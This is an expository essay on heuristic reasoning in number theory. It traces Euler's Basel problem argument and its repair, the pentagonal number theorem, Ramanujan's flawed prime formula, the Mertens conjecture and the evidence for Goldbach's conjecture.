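In 1650 Pietro Mengoli asked for the exact value of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ..., the sum of the reciprocals of the squares. This is now called the Basel problem. According to Siu's *Euler and Heuristic Reasoning*, John Wallis computed the sum to three decimal places in 1655 without recognising the number, and the Bernoulli brothers failed to find an exact value. Even approximating the sum takes work, because the series converges slowly. The first thousand terms add up to 1.6439, which is wrong in the third decimal place. Euler devised faster methods and had six correct decimals by 1731.

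Euler presented the exact value of the sum to the St Petersburg Academy on 5 December 1735. His argument in *On the sums of series of reciprocals* began from the fact that a polynomial is determined by its zeros and its value at 0. For example, a quadratic that equals 1 at x = 0 and has zeros at 2 and 5 must be (1 − x/2)(1 − x/5), which multiplies out to 1 − (1/2 + 1/5)x + x²/10. The coefficients are built from sums and products of the reciprocals of the zeros.

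The sine of an angle x, measured in radians, has an infinite series, and dividing the series by x gives

sin x / x = 1 − x²/6 + x⁴/120 − x⁶/5040 + ...

This function equals 1 at x = 0, and it is zero at π, −π, 2π, −2π and so on. Euler treated it as a polynomial of infinite degree and wrote it as a product over those zeros. Each pair, such as (1 − x/π)(1 + x/π), combines into one factor:

sin x / x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²) ...

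To get an x² term from the product, take the x² part of one factor and the 1 from all the others. The coefficient of x² is therefore −(1/π² + 1/4π² + 1/9π² + ...). In the series it is −1/6. Setting the two equal and multiplying by −π² gives

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... = π²/6 ≈ 1.644934

The higher coefficients give more sums. The coefficient of x⁴ in the series is 1/120, and in the product it is the sum of all products of two different terms from the list 1/π², 1/(4π²), 1/(9π²) and so on. The squares of those terms therefore add up to (1/6)² − 2/120 = 1/90, so 1 + 1/16 + 1/81 + ... = π⁴/90. Euler continued in this way up to the twelfth powers.

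### Why Euler believed the result

Euler already had an accurate numerical value for the sum. He multiplied it by six, took the square root, and got π to all eighteen decimal places that he printed. Numerical agreement can mislead, as it does with e^(π√163), which is very nearly a whole number. But Euler had derived π²/6 by a separate argument, not by searching for a formula that fitted the number.

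The method also reproduced results that others had reached independently. Euler applied it to the equation 1 − sin x = 0, whose zeros are π/2, −3π/2, 5π/2, −7π/2 and so on. The curve touches the axis at each of these points without crossing it, so each one counts twice. The coefficient of x in the series is −1, and in the product it is −(4/π)(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + ...). Hence

1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + ... = π/4

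which Gottfried Leibniz had found decades earlier. Euler called this a "great confirmation" for anyone who thought the method unreliable, and concluded that nobody should doubt the other results. Another choice of equation gave a series that Newton had published.

Euler was less sure in private. In *Another dissertation arising from the sums of series of powers*, published in 1743, he recalled that he had seen the weak point in his method at once. If the equation for the sine had other roots, in particular complex ones, which involve the square root of −1, all his sums would be wrong. He had also tried the method on an ellipse in place of a circle and got false sums, and he suspected that complex roots were the cause. He realised that the agreement with Leibniz's series showed only that the contributions of any complex roots must cancel out in that one sum. Daniel Bernoulli later wrote to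 him with the same objection and reported that the mathematician Gabriel Cramer shared it.

### Where the argument fails as a proof

The missing roots are only part of the trouble. *Eulers Horizonte*, a German study of Euler's methods, identifies two gaps. *Eulers Horizonte* (2025) notes that Euler assumed without proof that the sine has no other zeros, and also that zeros alone do not determine a function of this kind. The example it gives for the second gap is e^x sin x. Since e^x is never zero, the function e^x · sin x / x has exactly the same zeros as sin x / x, and it also equals 1 at x = 0. But its series begins

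1 + x + x²/3 + ...

If Euler's rule were valid for every such function, this one would have the same product as sin x / x. Comparing the coefficients of x² would then give −π²/3 for the sum of the reciprocal squares, which is impossible because every term is positive.

In that case the absurd answer reveals the error, but a different factor could hide it. The function e^(−x²/100) · sin x / x also has the same zeros and value at 0 as sin x / x, and Euler's rule would make the sum about 1.744. Nobody could reject that figure at sight, and only Euler's numerical estimate would have shown that it was wrong.

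A polynomial multiplied by e^x has the same zeros but is no longer a polynomial, so the rule that the zeros determine the function holds among polynomials. Euler applied the rule to a function that is not a polynomial, and his 1735 paper does not show that it still holds there.

### The proofs

Euler found a way to make the comparison with polynomials exact. In the 1743 dissertation, Euler used the fact that e^z is what (1 + z/n)^n approaches as n grows. This makes sin x the limit of the expressions

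[(1 + ix/n)^n − (1 − ix/n)^n] / 2i

where i is the square root of −1. Each of these is an ordinary polynomial in x. When n is odd it has degree n, and its zeros are the n numbers n·tan(kπ/n), where k runs from −(n − 1)/2 to (n − 1)/2. They are all real, and a polynomial of degree n has no room for more. As n grows, the zero for each k approaches kπ. With n = 101, for example, the first positive zero is 3.1426. Euler worked with the factors directly and took n to be an infinite number, but the idea is the same. He concluded that the sine has no complex roots.

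The zeros of these polynomials approach the zeros of the sine, but this is still not quite enough, as e^x shows again. The polynomial (1 + x/n)^n approaches e^x. All n of its zeros lie at −n, and they run off to infinity as n grows, which is why e^x has none. But each of them contributes 1/n to the coefficient of x, so together they always contribute 1. To complete Euler's proof, one has to show that nothing similar happens with the distant zeros of the sine polynomials. For an odd n, comparing coefficients gives an exact equation:

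the sum of 1/(n² tan²(kπ/n)), for k from 1 to (n − 1)/2, equals (n − 1)(n − 2)/6n²

The right side approaches 1/6, and each term on the left approaches 1/(k²π²). Because the tangent of an acute angle is larger than the angle itself, every term on the left is smaller than 1/(k²π²). The combined contribution of the terms with large k is therefore negligible, and the sum of the reciprocal squares is exactly π²/6.

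Euler did not give this estimate. He observed that each very distant factor is effectively constant, but infinitely many nearly constant factors can still multiply to something that varies, as (1 + x/n)^n does. *Euler and the Gammafunction* (2019) is therefore a little generous in calling his proof rigorous even by modern standards. *Interpreting the infinitesimal mathematics of Leibniz and Euler* (2016) makes the more cautious claim that his steps with infinite and infinitely small numbers have close counterparts in modern theories of such numbers.

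Euler also published a proof that does not mention zeros at all. *New Proofs of the Basel Problem using Stochastic Processes* (2021) describes it as an expansion of the arcsine, the inverse of the sine, which Euler published in French in 1743. The historian Paul Stäckel reprinted it in 1907 as a "forgotten treatise". The arcsine has the series

arcsin x = x + (1/2)·x³/3 + (1·3)/(2·4)·x⁵/5 + ...

Dividing both sides by √(1 − x²) and integrating from 0 to 1 gives π²/8 on the left. On the right, the fractions cancel and leave 1 + 1/9 + 1/25 + ..., the sum of the reciprocals of the odd squares. The reciprocals of the even squares make up a quarter of the full sum, so those of the odd squares make up three quarters, and the full sum is 4/3 of π²/8, or π²/6. Euler recalled that a method of this sort, using integration alone, had convinced him completely, although neither he nor anyone else could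 extend it to higher powers.

The general theory came in the nineteenth century. According to *Series for even powers of Pi by generalization Euler's method* (2024), Karl Weierstrass showed by complex analysis that Euler's procedure was right. More exactly, he proved that any function whose power series converges everywhere is a product over its zeros, with extra factors where the product would not otherwise converge, multiplied by e^g(x), where g is another function of the same kind. For e^x · sin x / x, g(x) is x. Euler had in effect assumed that g is 0 for sin x / x, which doesn't follow from Weierstrass's theorem alone. A later theorem by Jacques Hadamard implies that g has the form ax + b, because the sine grows no faster than an exponential. The function sin x / x takes the same value at x and −x, so a is 0, and it equals 1 at x = 0, so b is 0.

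Weierstrass's factor also shows what Euler's numerical checks achieved. If g were not zero, the sum of the reciprocal squares would differ from π²/6 by an amount depending on the coefficient of x² in g. Agreement to eighteen decimals showed that this coefficient is either zero or extremely small. The sum of the reciprocal fourth powers tested the next coefficient. Each check restricted one more of g's infinitely many coefficients.

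### The pentagonal number theorem

Euler was more candid about another result of the same period. He multiplied out the infinite product (1 − x)(1 − x²)(1 − x³)(1 − x⁴)... and found that nearly everything cancels:

1 − x − x² + x⁵ + x⁷ − x¹² − x¹⁵ + x²² + x²⁶ − ...

The signs change after every second term. The exponents 1, 5, 12 and 22 are pentagonal numbers, which count the dots in a growing pattern of pentagons and come from the formula k(3k − 1)/2. The exponents 2, 7, 15 and 26 come from the same formula with k = −1, −2, −3 and −4.

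According to *Euler and the pentagonal number theorem*, Jordan Bell's history of the subject, the earliest reference to the pentagonal number theorem in Euler's correspondence is in a letter Daniel Bernoulli sent him on 28 January 1741. Euler discussed it with Niklaus Bernoulli the next year. He had no argument for it as good as the one for π²/6. He had multiplied out the product, seen the pattern hold for term after term, and asked friends for a proof, which they couldn't find either. He still described such results as "true even without being demonstrated".

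From the unproved theorem Euler derived a rule about divisors. Write σ(n) for the sum of all the numbers that divide n, so that σ(12) = 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28. His rule computes each value from earlier ones:

σ(n) = σ(n − 1) + σ(n − 2) − σ(n − 5) − σ(n − 7) + σ(n − 12) + ...

The list stops when the number in brackets would be negative, and if σ(0) appears, n replaces it. For 12 this gives σ(11) + σ(10) − σ(7) − σ(5) + 12, which is 12 + 18 − 8 − 6 + 12 = 28. Euler checked every number up to 20, then 101 and 301. For 301, which is 7 × 43, both the rule and the direct calculation give 352.

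The checks up to 20 add no evidence beyond the multiplication, because anyone who has multiplied out the product as far as x^20 can deduce the divisor rule up to 20 by algebra. The check at 301 is stronger evidence because it goes beyond the twenty terms that Euler mentioned having found, so it could have failed.

Euler's published proof appeared in 1760. Fabian Franklin's proof, published in 1881, shows why the cancellation happens. The coefficient of x^n counts the ways of writing n as a sum of different whole numbers, adding 1 for each sum with an even number of parts and subtracting 1 for each sum with an odd number. For 6 the sums are 6, 5 + 1, 4 + 2 and 3 + 2 + 1, two of each kind, so the coefficient is 0. Franklin paired sums that have an even number of parts with sums that have an odd number, leaving one sum unpaired when n is one of Euler's exponents and none otherwise. Mathematicians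 still look for new proofs, such as the one in *A probabilistic proof of Euler's pentagonal number theorem* (2025).

In 2008 a mathematician reading Euler's remarks on the theorem asked the philosopher Peter Smith whether a person can know that a statement is true before anyone has proved it. Smith (2008) answered that it depends on the person's grounds. Someone who believes a true statement only because it holds in small cases has a bad reason and has made something like a lucky guess. By that standard Euler's case for π²/6 was much better than his case for the pentagonal number theorem, because it drew on several kinds of evidence, while the case for the pentagonal number theorem rested almost entirely on a pattern in the first terms of one series.

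### How much an analogy can support

The mathematician George Pólya, who wrote on guessing and plausible reasoning in the 1950s, used both episodes as models. He thought Euler's step from polynomials to the sine was, in strict logic, an outright fallacy, because it applied a rule to a case the rule does not cover. But mathematicians before Euler had moved successfully from finite sums to infinite ones, which gave Euler some reason to try. After making the step, Euler examined its consequences rather than its grounds. Pólya concluded from this that a conjecture becomes more credible when someone verifies a new consequence of it, and also when an analogous conjecture becomes more credible.

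Pólya also described a case in which the consequence itself was unproved. Euler thought that every number of the form 8n + 3 is a square plus twice a prime, as 19 is 9 + 2 × 5 (he counted 1 as a prime). He showed that this would imply that every whole number is a sum of three triangular numbers (0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on). He believed the second statement, so he became more confident of the first. Barry Mazur calls this a "transport of plausibility" in *Is it plausible* (2023). Carl Friedrich Gauss proved the statement about triangular numbers in 1796. That strengthened the case for Euler's conjecture but did not prove it, since a false statement can have true consequences.

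Nappo, Cangiotti and Sisti (2022), in *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy*, tried to make Pólya's idea more precise. They describe an analogy in terms of a bridge, a hypothesis that some underlying connection carries results from the familiar subject to the new one. A result in the familiar subject supports the conjecture if both are more likely when the bridge is real and two weaker conditions also hold. If a mathematician gives the bridge no credence, the analogy gives no support.

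The strength of Euler's evidence depends on which bridging assumption it is meant to support. The assumption that all infinite series can be factorised like polynomials is false. The ellipse was already evidence against it, and e^x · sin x / x is a counterexample. Euler's decimal calculations and the series of Leibniz and Newton supported the narrower assumption that the sine can be factorised in this way, and made it very likely. He was therefore right to be confident of his sums well before he could prove them, but he had no comparable reason to trust the method on a function he had not tested.

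Even before Euler ran any tests, the analogy gave him a formula worth testing. The philosopher Paul Bartha thinks that analogies in mathematics only make a conjecture plausible enough to take seriously before anyone looks for further evidence. Nappo and colleagues think that an analogy can also be evidence for the conjecture, and they object that Bartha's account treats good and bad analogies alike. In their example, the square has the largest area among rectangles with a given perimeter, which makes it plausible that the cube has the largest volume among boxes whose edges have a given total length. But one can also write the area xy in a contrived way, with exponents that depend on the number of dimensions and an extra sine term that reduces to a constant. Changing 2 to 3 throughout then produces a strange expression in x, y and z. Nobody has reason to expect a cube to maximise it, although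 the starting theorem is the same and the formulas match.

They know of no formal rule that separates such cases. They think mathematicians learn through training to tell a deep resemblance from a superficial one, and that formal methods can only describe what follows once someone has judged that a bridge deserves some credence.

Euler's work on solid shapes shows that his trained judgement was sound but incomplete. A polygon has as many corners as sides, and in 1750 he looked for a similar law for solids with flat faces. He found that the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is always 2. A cube, for example, gives 8 − 12 + 6. He told Christian Goldbach that he could not yet prove it, and Siu notes that the proof he later gave was insufficient. Augustin-Louis Cauchy gave a better one in 1811. He imagined removing a face, flattening the rest and taking it apart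 triangle by triangle, which leaves the count unchanged at each step. Nappo and colleagues consider this analogy between solids much stronger than any resemblance between the formulas for polygons and solids, because it is hard to see how a convex solid could fail to flatten this way. But the law is false for some solids that are not convex. A square picture frame with flat, bevelled sides has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0.

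## Ramanujan's prime formula and two patterns that broke

Euler worried that the sine might have complex roots, which would have made his sums wrong, and he eventually argued that it has none. Srinivasa Ramanujan (1887–1920), a clerk in the accounts department of the Madras Port Trust, similarly assumed that a function that governs the primes has no complex roots. It has infinitely many, and because of them a formula he trusted was wrong.

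### Ramanujan's record

Ramanujan was largely self-taught. One of his main sources was George Carr's compilation of about 5,000 results, which included few proofs. Between about 1903 and 1914, he filled three notebooks with his own results in much the same style, with hardly any hint of how he found them. Popular accounts attribute the results to flashes of insight, or to a goddess who gave him formulas in dreams. The mathematician Bruce Berndt, who spent more than twenty years proving the entries, rejects these explanations. In an interview by Krishnakumar (2012), *Rediscovering Ramanujan*, Berndt suggested that Ramanujan worked on a slate because he could not afford paper, and copied only the results into his notebooks.

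If Berndt is right, Ramanujan had reasons he never wrote down, and some of them are lost. Berndt told Dixit (2024), in *Fifty Golden Years with Ramanujan*, that he had no idea how Ramanujan reached many of his modular equations, which relate values of certain functions to one another. Berndt proved them with a theory Ramanujan did not use. So nobody can tell how much of Ramanujan's confidence came from intuition and how much from calculations he could have shown a colleague.

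Berndt counted 3,254 entries in the notebooks. He told Rao, in *Prof. Bruce C. Berndt*, that the total depends on what one counts as a result. He counted five examples of a theorem as one entry, and someone else might get 3,000 or 3,500. He told Krishnakumar that, apart from misprints, there were "maybe five or ten" serious mistakes, though he had not kept a tally. By those figures, about 99.7% or more of the entries were correct, and by 2024 mathematicians had proved essentially all the correct ones.

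That is a remarkable record for someone who wrote down almost no proofs, but the notebooks consist largely of exact formulas, such as those for integrals and infinite series. Ramanujan could test such a formula by working out both sides to several decimal places, which gave him the quick feedback that trains intuition. He had no such test for claims about how closely a function follows the number of primes, however far one counts. Berndt found that most of Ramanujan's mistakes were in this area.

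### What Ramanujan claimed about the primes

On 16 January 1913 Ramanujan wrote to G. H. Hardy, a number theorist at Cambridge. The letter contained at least eleven pages of results, according to *Who Was Ramanujan?* (Wolfram, 2016), and Ramanujan sent a second letter on 27 February. Hardy went through them with his colleague J. E. Littlewood and concluded that Ramanujan was a genius, although some of the formulas were already known and others, as a film review in the journal *Inference* notes, were incorrect as stated.

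Ramanujan claimed that 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + ... equals −1/12. The ordinary sum grows without limit, but the claim has a sound meaning in terms of the zeta function, ζ(s). When s is greater than 1, ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ..., so ζ(2) is Euler's π²/6. Mathematicians extend the function to other values of s, where the sum does not converge. At s = −1 the terms of the sum become 1 + 2 + 3 + ..., and the extended function equals −1/12. Ramanujan reached this correct value with his own method for handling divergent series. He also used such series in his work on the primes.

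π(x) is the number of primes up to x, and this π is unrelated to the one used for circles. For example, π(10) is 4, because the primes up to 10 are 2, 3, 5 and 7. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, ln n is about 13.8, so roughly one number in fourteen is prime. Adding up 1/ln n for every n from 2 to x therefore gives an estimate of π(x), as *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) explains. The area under the curve 1/ln t gives almost the same figure. The logarithmic integral, li(x), is this area measured from 0 to x, with a convention for the point t = 1, where the curve goes to infinity.

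There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and li(1,000,000) is about 78,628, which is too high by 130, or less than 0.2%. In 1896, Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently proved the prime number theorem, which states that the ratio of π(x) to li(x) approaches 1 as x grows, although the difference between them also grows.

Ramanujan thought he could do much better. He told Hardy that he had a function whose difference from π(x) was generally zero or some small number, however large x became. One version of it was

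li(x) − ½ li(√x) − ⅓ li(x^(1/3)) − ⅕ li(x^(1/5)) + ⅙ li(x^(1/6)) − ...

Bernhard Riemann had introduced the same function in 1859. It has extra terms because li(x) is closer to a count in which the square of a prime counts as a half, its cube as a third, and so on. Estimating the number of primes alone means subtracting those contributions. Up to a million there are 168 squares of primes, which account for 84 of the excess of 130.

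The table shows how far li(x) and Riemann's function are from the true count, with a minus sign where the estimate is too low.

| x | π(x) | Error of li(x) | Error of Riemann's function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 168 | 10 | 0 |
| 10^6 | 78,498 | 130 | 29 |
| 10^9 | 50,847,534 | 1,701 | −79 |
| 10^12 | 37,607,912,018 | 38,263 | −1,476 |
| 10^15 | 29,844,570,422,669 | 1,052,619 | 73,218 |

Riemann's function is a much better estimate than li(x), but its error doesn't stay near zero. Riemann knew that it was only part of the answer, and his full formula has another term for every complex zero of the zeta function, meaning every non-real number at which ζ is 0. Each pair of these zeros contributes a wave that is sometimes positive and sometimes negative and gets taller as x grows. The wave from the lowest pair is about 10 high when x is a million and about 5,000 high when x is a trillion.

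Ramanujan left out all the waves. Hardy later described his theory as "what the theory might be if the Zeta-function had no complex zeros", in a passage quoted in an answer to the StanOverflow question *What did Ramanujan get wrong* (2017). Hardy blamed Ramanujan's ignorance of complex analysis (the calculus of functions of a complex variable) and his wholesale use of divergent series. He wrote that invalid proofs were to be expected, but that many of the results were also false. *Ramanujan's Theory of Prime Numbers* traces part of the trouble to an assumption that all the zeros of the zeta function are real.

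Hardy told Ramanujan in March 1913 that the formula was wrong, and Ramanujan disagreed. In his reply, *S. Ramanujan to G.H. Hardy* (1913), he wrote that he had been in possession of his method for eight years, enclosed what he regarded as a proof, and predicted that any omitted terms would be "of a very low order". He also wrote that his expression would be good enough for practical purposes, and he was right, since at 10^15 it is out by only about two parts in a billion. The rest of his defence failed because the omitted waves grow without limit.

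Ramanujan had a heuristic argument, not a sudden hunch, and he mistook it for a proof. Euler also had a heuristic argument in 1735, but he saw where it was weak and went on to look for a better one. Ramanujan had not learned the mathematics that would have shown him the weak point in his.

### The lead that li(x) loses

In every row of the table, li(x) is larger than π(x). Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed this pattern in the nineteenth century. According to *New bounds for the prime counting function π(x)* (2014), he found that it holds for every x up to 3,000,000 and conjectured that it always does. By 2014 David Platt and Tim Trudgian had verified it up to 1.39 × 10^17, and Jan Büthe has since verified it up to 10^19. Nobody has computed a value of π(x) that is larger than li(x).

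Littlewood proved in 1914 that such values exist, and that the lead changes infinitely often. Riemann's formula makes this less surprising. The squares of primes put li(x) ahead by about √x/ln x. The waves from the complex zeros have heights proportional to √x/ln x, but the tallest reaches only about a seventh of it. For π(x) to overtake li(x), many waves have to rise together to cancel the squares' contribution. Littlewood showed that the combined waves sometimes exceed √x/ln x by a factor that grows without limit, though only as fast as ln ln ln x.

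His proof gave no clue to where the first overtaking would be. *A new bound for the smallest x with π(x) > li(x)* stresses that his method could not supply a figure even in principle. Littlewood's student Stanley Skewes found one in 1933, on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true. He showed that π(x) overtakes li(x) somewhere below

10^(10^(10^34))

which people long cited as the largest number with any interesting mathematical meaning, according to *Prime Number Races*. In 1955 he managed without the assumption, but 34 became 964.

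In 1966 R. Sherman Lehman lowered the bound to 1.65 × 10^1165 by a method that later researchers refined. Nobody can count primes that far, but Lehman could use the zeros of the zeta function to calculate an average of π(x) − li(x) over a short interval. If the average is positive, π(x) must exceed li(x) somewhere in the interval. *A new bound for the smallest x with π(x) > li(x)* uses this approach to prove that π(x) exceeds li(x) for at least 10^154 consecutive whole numbers near 1.4 × 10^316.

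Carter Bays and Richard Hudson gave evidence that this is the first overtaking. *Correlations of error terms for weighted prime counting functions* (2025) calls the evidence convincing, but it isn't a proof, and an earlier overtaking could still lie between 10^19 and 10^316.

Gauss's observation was nearly right. In 1994, Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated that π(x) exceeds li(x) for about 0.00000026 of all numbers, on a scale that gives every tenfold range equal weight. They assumed the Riemann hypothesis and another unproved statement about the zeros. An average version of Gauss's claim needs only the Riemann hypothesis. *The centre of mass of the primes* (2026) cites a proof by Johnston that the hypothesis is true exactly when the total of π(t) − li(t) from 2 to x is negative for every x above 2. *The Waring-Goldbach problem in short intervals under the Generalized Riemann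 Hypothesis* (2026) describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean. If that proof is correct, the average version is a theorem too.

### The Mertens conjecture

In 1897 Franz Mertens published a conjecture about a running total of scores assigned to the whole numbers. If some prime divides a number more than once, as 2 does with 12 = 2 × 2 × 3, the score is 0. Otherwise the score is +1 if the number has an even count of prime factors and −1 if the count is odd. The number 1 has no prime factors, so its score is +1. Mathematicians call the score of n the Möbius function, μ(n), and write M(x) for the total of the scores up to x.

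| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ(n) | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| M(n) | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

Mertens conjectured that M(x) lies between −√x and √x for every x greater than 1. For example, M(5) is −2, and √5 is about 2.24. Thomas Stieltjes had proposed the same bounds in an 1885 letter to Charles Hermite. A proof would have implied the Riemann hypothesis.

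Mertens had checked every x below 10,000 by hand, according to *Picking up the partial sums of the Möbius function problem* (2026). By 1979 Henri Cohen and François Dress had reached 7.8 billion by computer, and Hurst (2016), in *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture*, computed M(x) for every x up to 10^16. From x = 33 to the end of that range, M(x) stayed within ±0.571√x, more than 40% below the limit of √x in size.

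A comparison with coin tosses nevertheless suggested that the conjecture was false. Whether a large number has an even or an odd number of prime factors seems to follow no pattern, so suppose that a coin toss decided each non-zero score. About 61% of numbers (6/π²) have such a score. After x numbers the total would typically be about 0.78√x away from zero, and at a given x it would be beyond Mertens's limit about one time in five. The law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem on random walks, counts even more heavily against the conjecture. If someone tosses a fair coin for ever, the difference between heads and tails is certain to exceed, infinitely often, any fixed multiple of the square root of the number of tosses. *Randomness of Mobius coefficents and brownian motion* (2021) uses this law to explain why the conjecture fails.

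The comparison with coin tosses is not exact. Coin tosses would put the total outside 0.571√x nearly half the time, but M(x) never went that far between 33 and 10^16. This could reasonably have suggested that the scores follow a hidden rule that keeps M(x) within bounds, but a rule could make M(x) vary somewhat less than a random walk without confining it for ever. Nobody had a reason to expect the limit to be exactly √x.

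In 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele settled the question. Like π(x), the ratio M(x)/√x is essentially a sum of waves, one for each pair of complex zeros of the zeta function. The tallest wave is only about 0.18 high, so the ratio can pass 1 only where many waves are near their peaks together. Trying one value after another is hopeless. Odlyzko and te Riele instead used a 1982 algorithm by Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász that finds short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. They built a lattice whose short vectors corresponded to positions where dozens of the tallest waves nearly line up.

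At the position they found, a smoothed version of the sum exceeded 1.06. Waves that line up once will come arbitrarily close to lining up again, infinitely often, and a theorem that grew out of Albert Ingham's work in the 1940s extends this from the smoothed sum to M(x)/√x. *Disproof of the Mertens Conjecture*, by Odlyzko and te Riele, therefore proved that M(x) exceeds 1.06√x infinitely often, without identifying any such x. It also showed that M(x) falls below −1.009√x. Hurst has since improved these bounds to 1.826 and −1.838.

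Nobody has found a counterexample to the Mertens conjecture yet. János Pintz showed how to calculate a limit below which one must exist, and Kim and Nguyen (2025), in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*, used better lattice algorithms to lower it to about e^(1.96 × 10^19), a number with about 8.5 billion billion digits. Tadej Kotnik and Jan van de Lune had earlier extrapolated that the first counterexample would be at about e^(5.15 × 10^23), which was far too high. *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025) still gives Kim and Nguyen's limit as the best known, and describes trying to find the exact location as futile for now.

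### Why the exceptions were out of sight

Gowers's near-whole number, e^(π√163), shows the same thing on a small scale, and the theory of modular forms explains both why it comes so close and why it misses. An important function in that theory, the j-function, has the series 1/q + 744 + 196,884q + ... At q = −e^(−π√163) its value is exactly −640,320^3, and rearranging the series gives

e^(π√163) = 640,320^3 + 744 − 196,884/e^(π√163) + ...

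The last term shown is about 0.00000000000075, which accounts for the whole visible discrepancy. The same argument works for e^(π√43) and e^(π√67), which fall short of whole numbers by about 0.0002 and 0.0000013. The family ends at 163, although someone who saw the gaps shrink across these three cases might expect the next one to come closer still. Ramanujan knew about such near misses and published several others in 1914, including e^(π√58), which is 24,591,257,751.99999982...

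Gowers adds that simple definitions often lead to enormous numbers, so a first exception can easily lie out of reach. That is true, but it is a poor reason to distrust every calculation. How far to trust one depends on whether something that could break the pattern would have appeared in the range checked. The waves missing from Ramanujan's formula are invisible at 1,000, where the error of his function rounds to zero, but they are plain by a billion. The waves that let π(x) overtake li(x) are as tall at a million as at 10^316, relative to the contribution of the squares, but they very rarely line up.

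In the Mertens case the useful range grows even more slowly. *Picking up the partial sums of the Möbius function problem* records a current conjecture that the largest values of M(x)/√x grow like (ln ln ln x)^(5/4). This expression is about 0.75 at 10,000, where Mertens stopped, and about 1.37 at 10^16, where Hurst stopped. Hurst checked a trillion times as many cases, but the expression less than doubled, so his calculation was a much weaker test of Mertens's conjecture than one would expect from the number of cases.

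A related claim is still open. Stieltjes told Hermite he could prove that M(x)/√x stays within some fixed limits, without saying that they were −1 and 1. He never published the proof, and *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) reports that nobody found one among his papers. Odlyzko and te Riele did not refute this claim, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't settle it either, because it implies only that M(x) eventually stays below x raised to any power above a half, such as x^0.51. Every computed value of M(x) fits Stieltjes's claim, but *A systems theoretic look at the Riemann zeta function* (2026) reports a general belief that the ratio is unbounded.

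## Goldbach's conjecture and belief without proof

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 1984 is 1979 + 5. Christian Goldbach raised it in a letter to Euler in 1742. Number theorists are close to certain that it is true but doubt Stieltjes's claim, although in both cases the computed values are only a tiny sample.

### Where the problem stands

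The conjecture was still open in November 2026, although mathematicians and AI systems had recently proved several results close to it. Much of this work concerns possible exceptions, meaning even numbers that are not the sum of two primes. In *Fourth moments of prime exponential sums and exceptional sets*, Li and Liu (2026) showed that the number of exceptions up to X grows no faster than roughly √X. Their proof needs a limit on the location of the zeros of Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. OpenAI had proved such a limit in September, as Althöfer, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The exceptional set of Goldbach numbers among polynomial values*.

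A bound of √X still allows roughly 10^20 exceptions among the numbers up to 10^40. Even assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which puts all the relevant zeros on one line, no known method improves on this bound, which Hardy and Littlewood obtained under that assumption in 1924. The survey *The exceptional set of the Goldbach problem* (2026) calls a proof for every even number "clearly out of reach". *Landau's problems through ratios of L-functions* (2026) proves a theorem on Goldbach's problem, but only by assuming a Riemann hypothesis and a further unproved hypothesis.

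凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a proof by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of a statement weaker than Goldbach's conjecture. The statement is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. A prime has one prime factor, so Goldbach's conjecture would imply this. But the weaker statement also allows sums such as 20 = 8 + 12, where each number has three prime factors. In 2024 Alexander Mangerel proved it for all sufficiently large even numbers, assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The new proof covers every even number above 2 without that assumption, and it has been checked in Lean.

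### Checked cases and growing counts

The simplest reason to believe Goldbach's conjecture is that computers have confirmed it for every even number up to about 4 × 10^18. Gowers suspects that a mathematician who knew only this would think the conjecture probably true, but would worry that it might be one of the rare problems whose first counterexample is enormous. For example, li(x) overestimates the number of primes up to x, and mathematicians don't expect the first exception before about 10^316.

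The second reason comes from counting. Write G(n) for the number of ways to write n as a sum of two primes, ignoring their order. G(12) is 1, because 5 + 7 is the only way, and G(100) is 6:

3 + 97, 11 + 89, 17 + 83, 29 + 71, 41 + 59, 47 + 53

G(n), the number of ways to write an even number n as the sum of two primes, rises and falls from one even number to the next but tends to grow. *Non-deductive justification in mathematics* (Paseau, 2023) reports that G(n) is at least 500 for every even number checked beyond 100,000. A counterexample to the conjecture would have G(n) = 0, so the most likely counterexamples are small even numbers, where G(n) is lowest, and computers have checked all of these.

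Goldbach's conjecture requires only one pair of primes for each even number, and the counts for large even numbers far exceed that. For the conjecture to fail at a large number, a count that should be in the trillions or more would have to be zero.

### The random model of the primes

The third reason is that mathematicians can predict G(n) closely without looking for any pairs. They treat the primes as randomly chosen numbers, subject to a few obvious constraints. The model gives a number t a probability of 1/ln t of being prime, which matches how common primes are near t.

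Take n = 1,000,000. If t and 1,000,000 − t were prime independently of each other, the chance that both are prime would be

1/(ln t × ln(1,000,000 − t))

Adding this up for every t from 2 to 500,000 gives about 3,077 expected pairs. The true number is 5,402, so this first version of the model is badly wrong. It is even worse for odd numbers, predicting about 3,077 pairs for 1,000,001, which has none. Two primes can have an odd sum only if one of them is 2, and 999,999 is divisible by 3.

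The error comes from treating the two numbers as independent. Whether a small prime divides 1,000,000 − t depends on the remainder when t is divided by that prime, and the model has to include this dependence for each small prime.

Two numbers chosen independently at random are both odd, and so not divisible by the prime 2, a quarter of the time. But if t is odd, 1,000,000 − t is odd too, so t and 1,000,000 − t are both odd half the time. This doubles the expected number of prime pairs.

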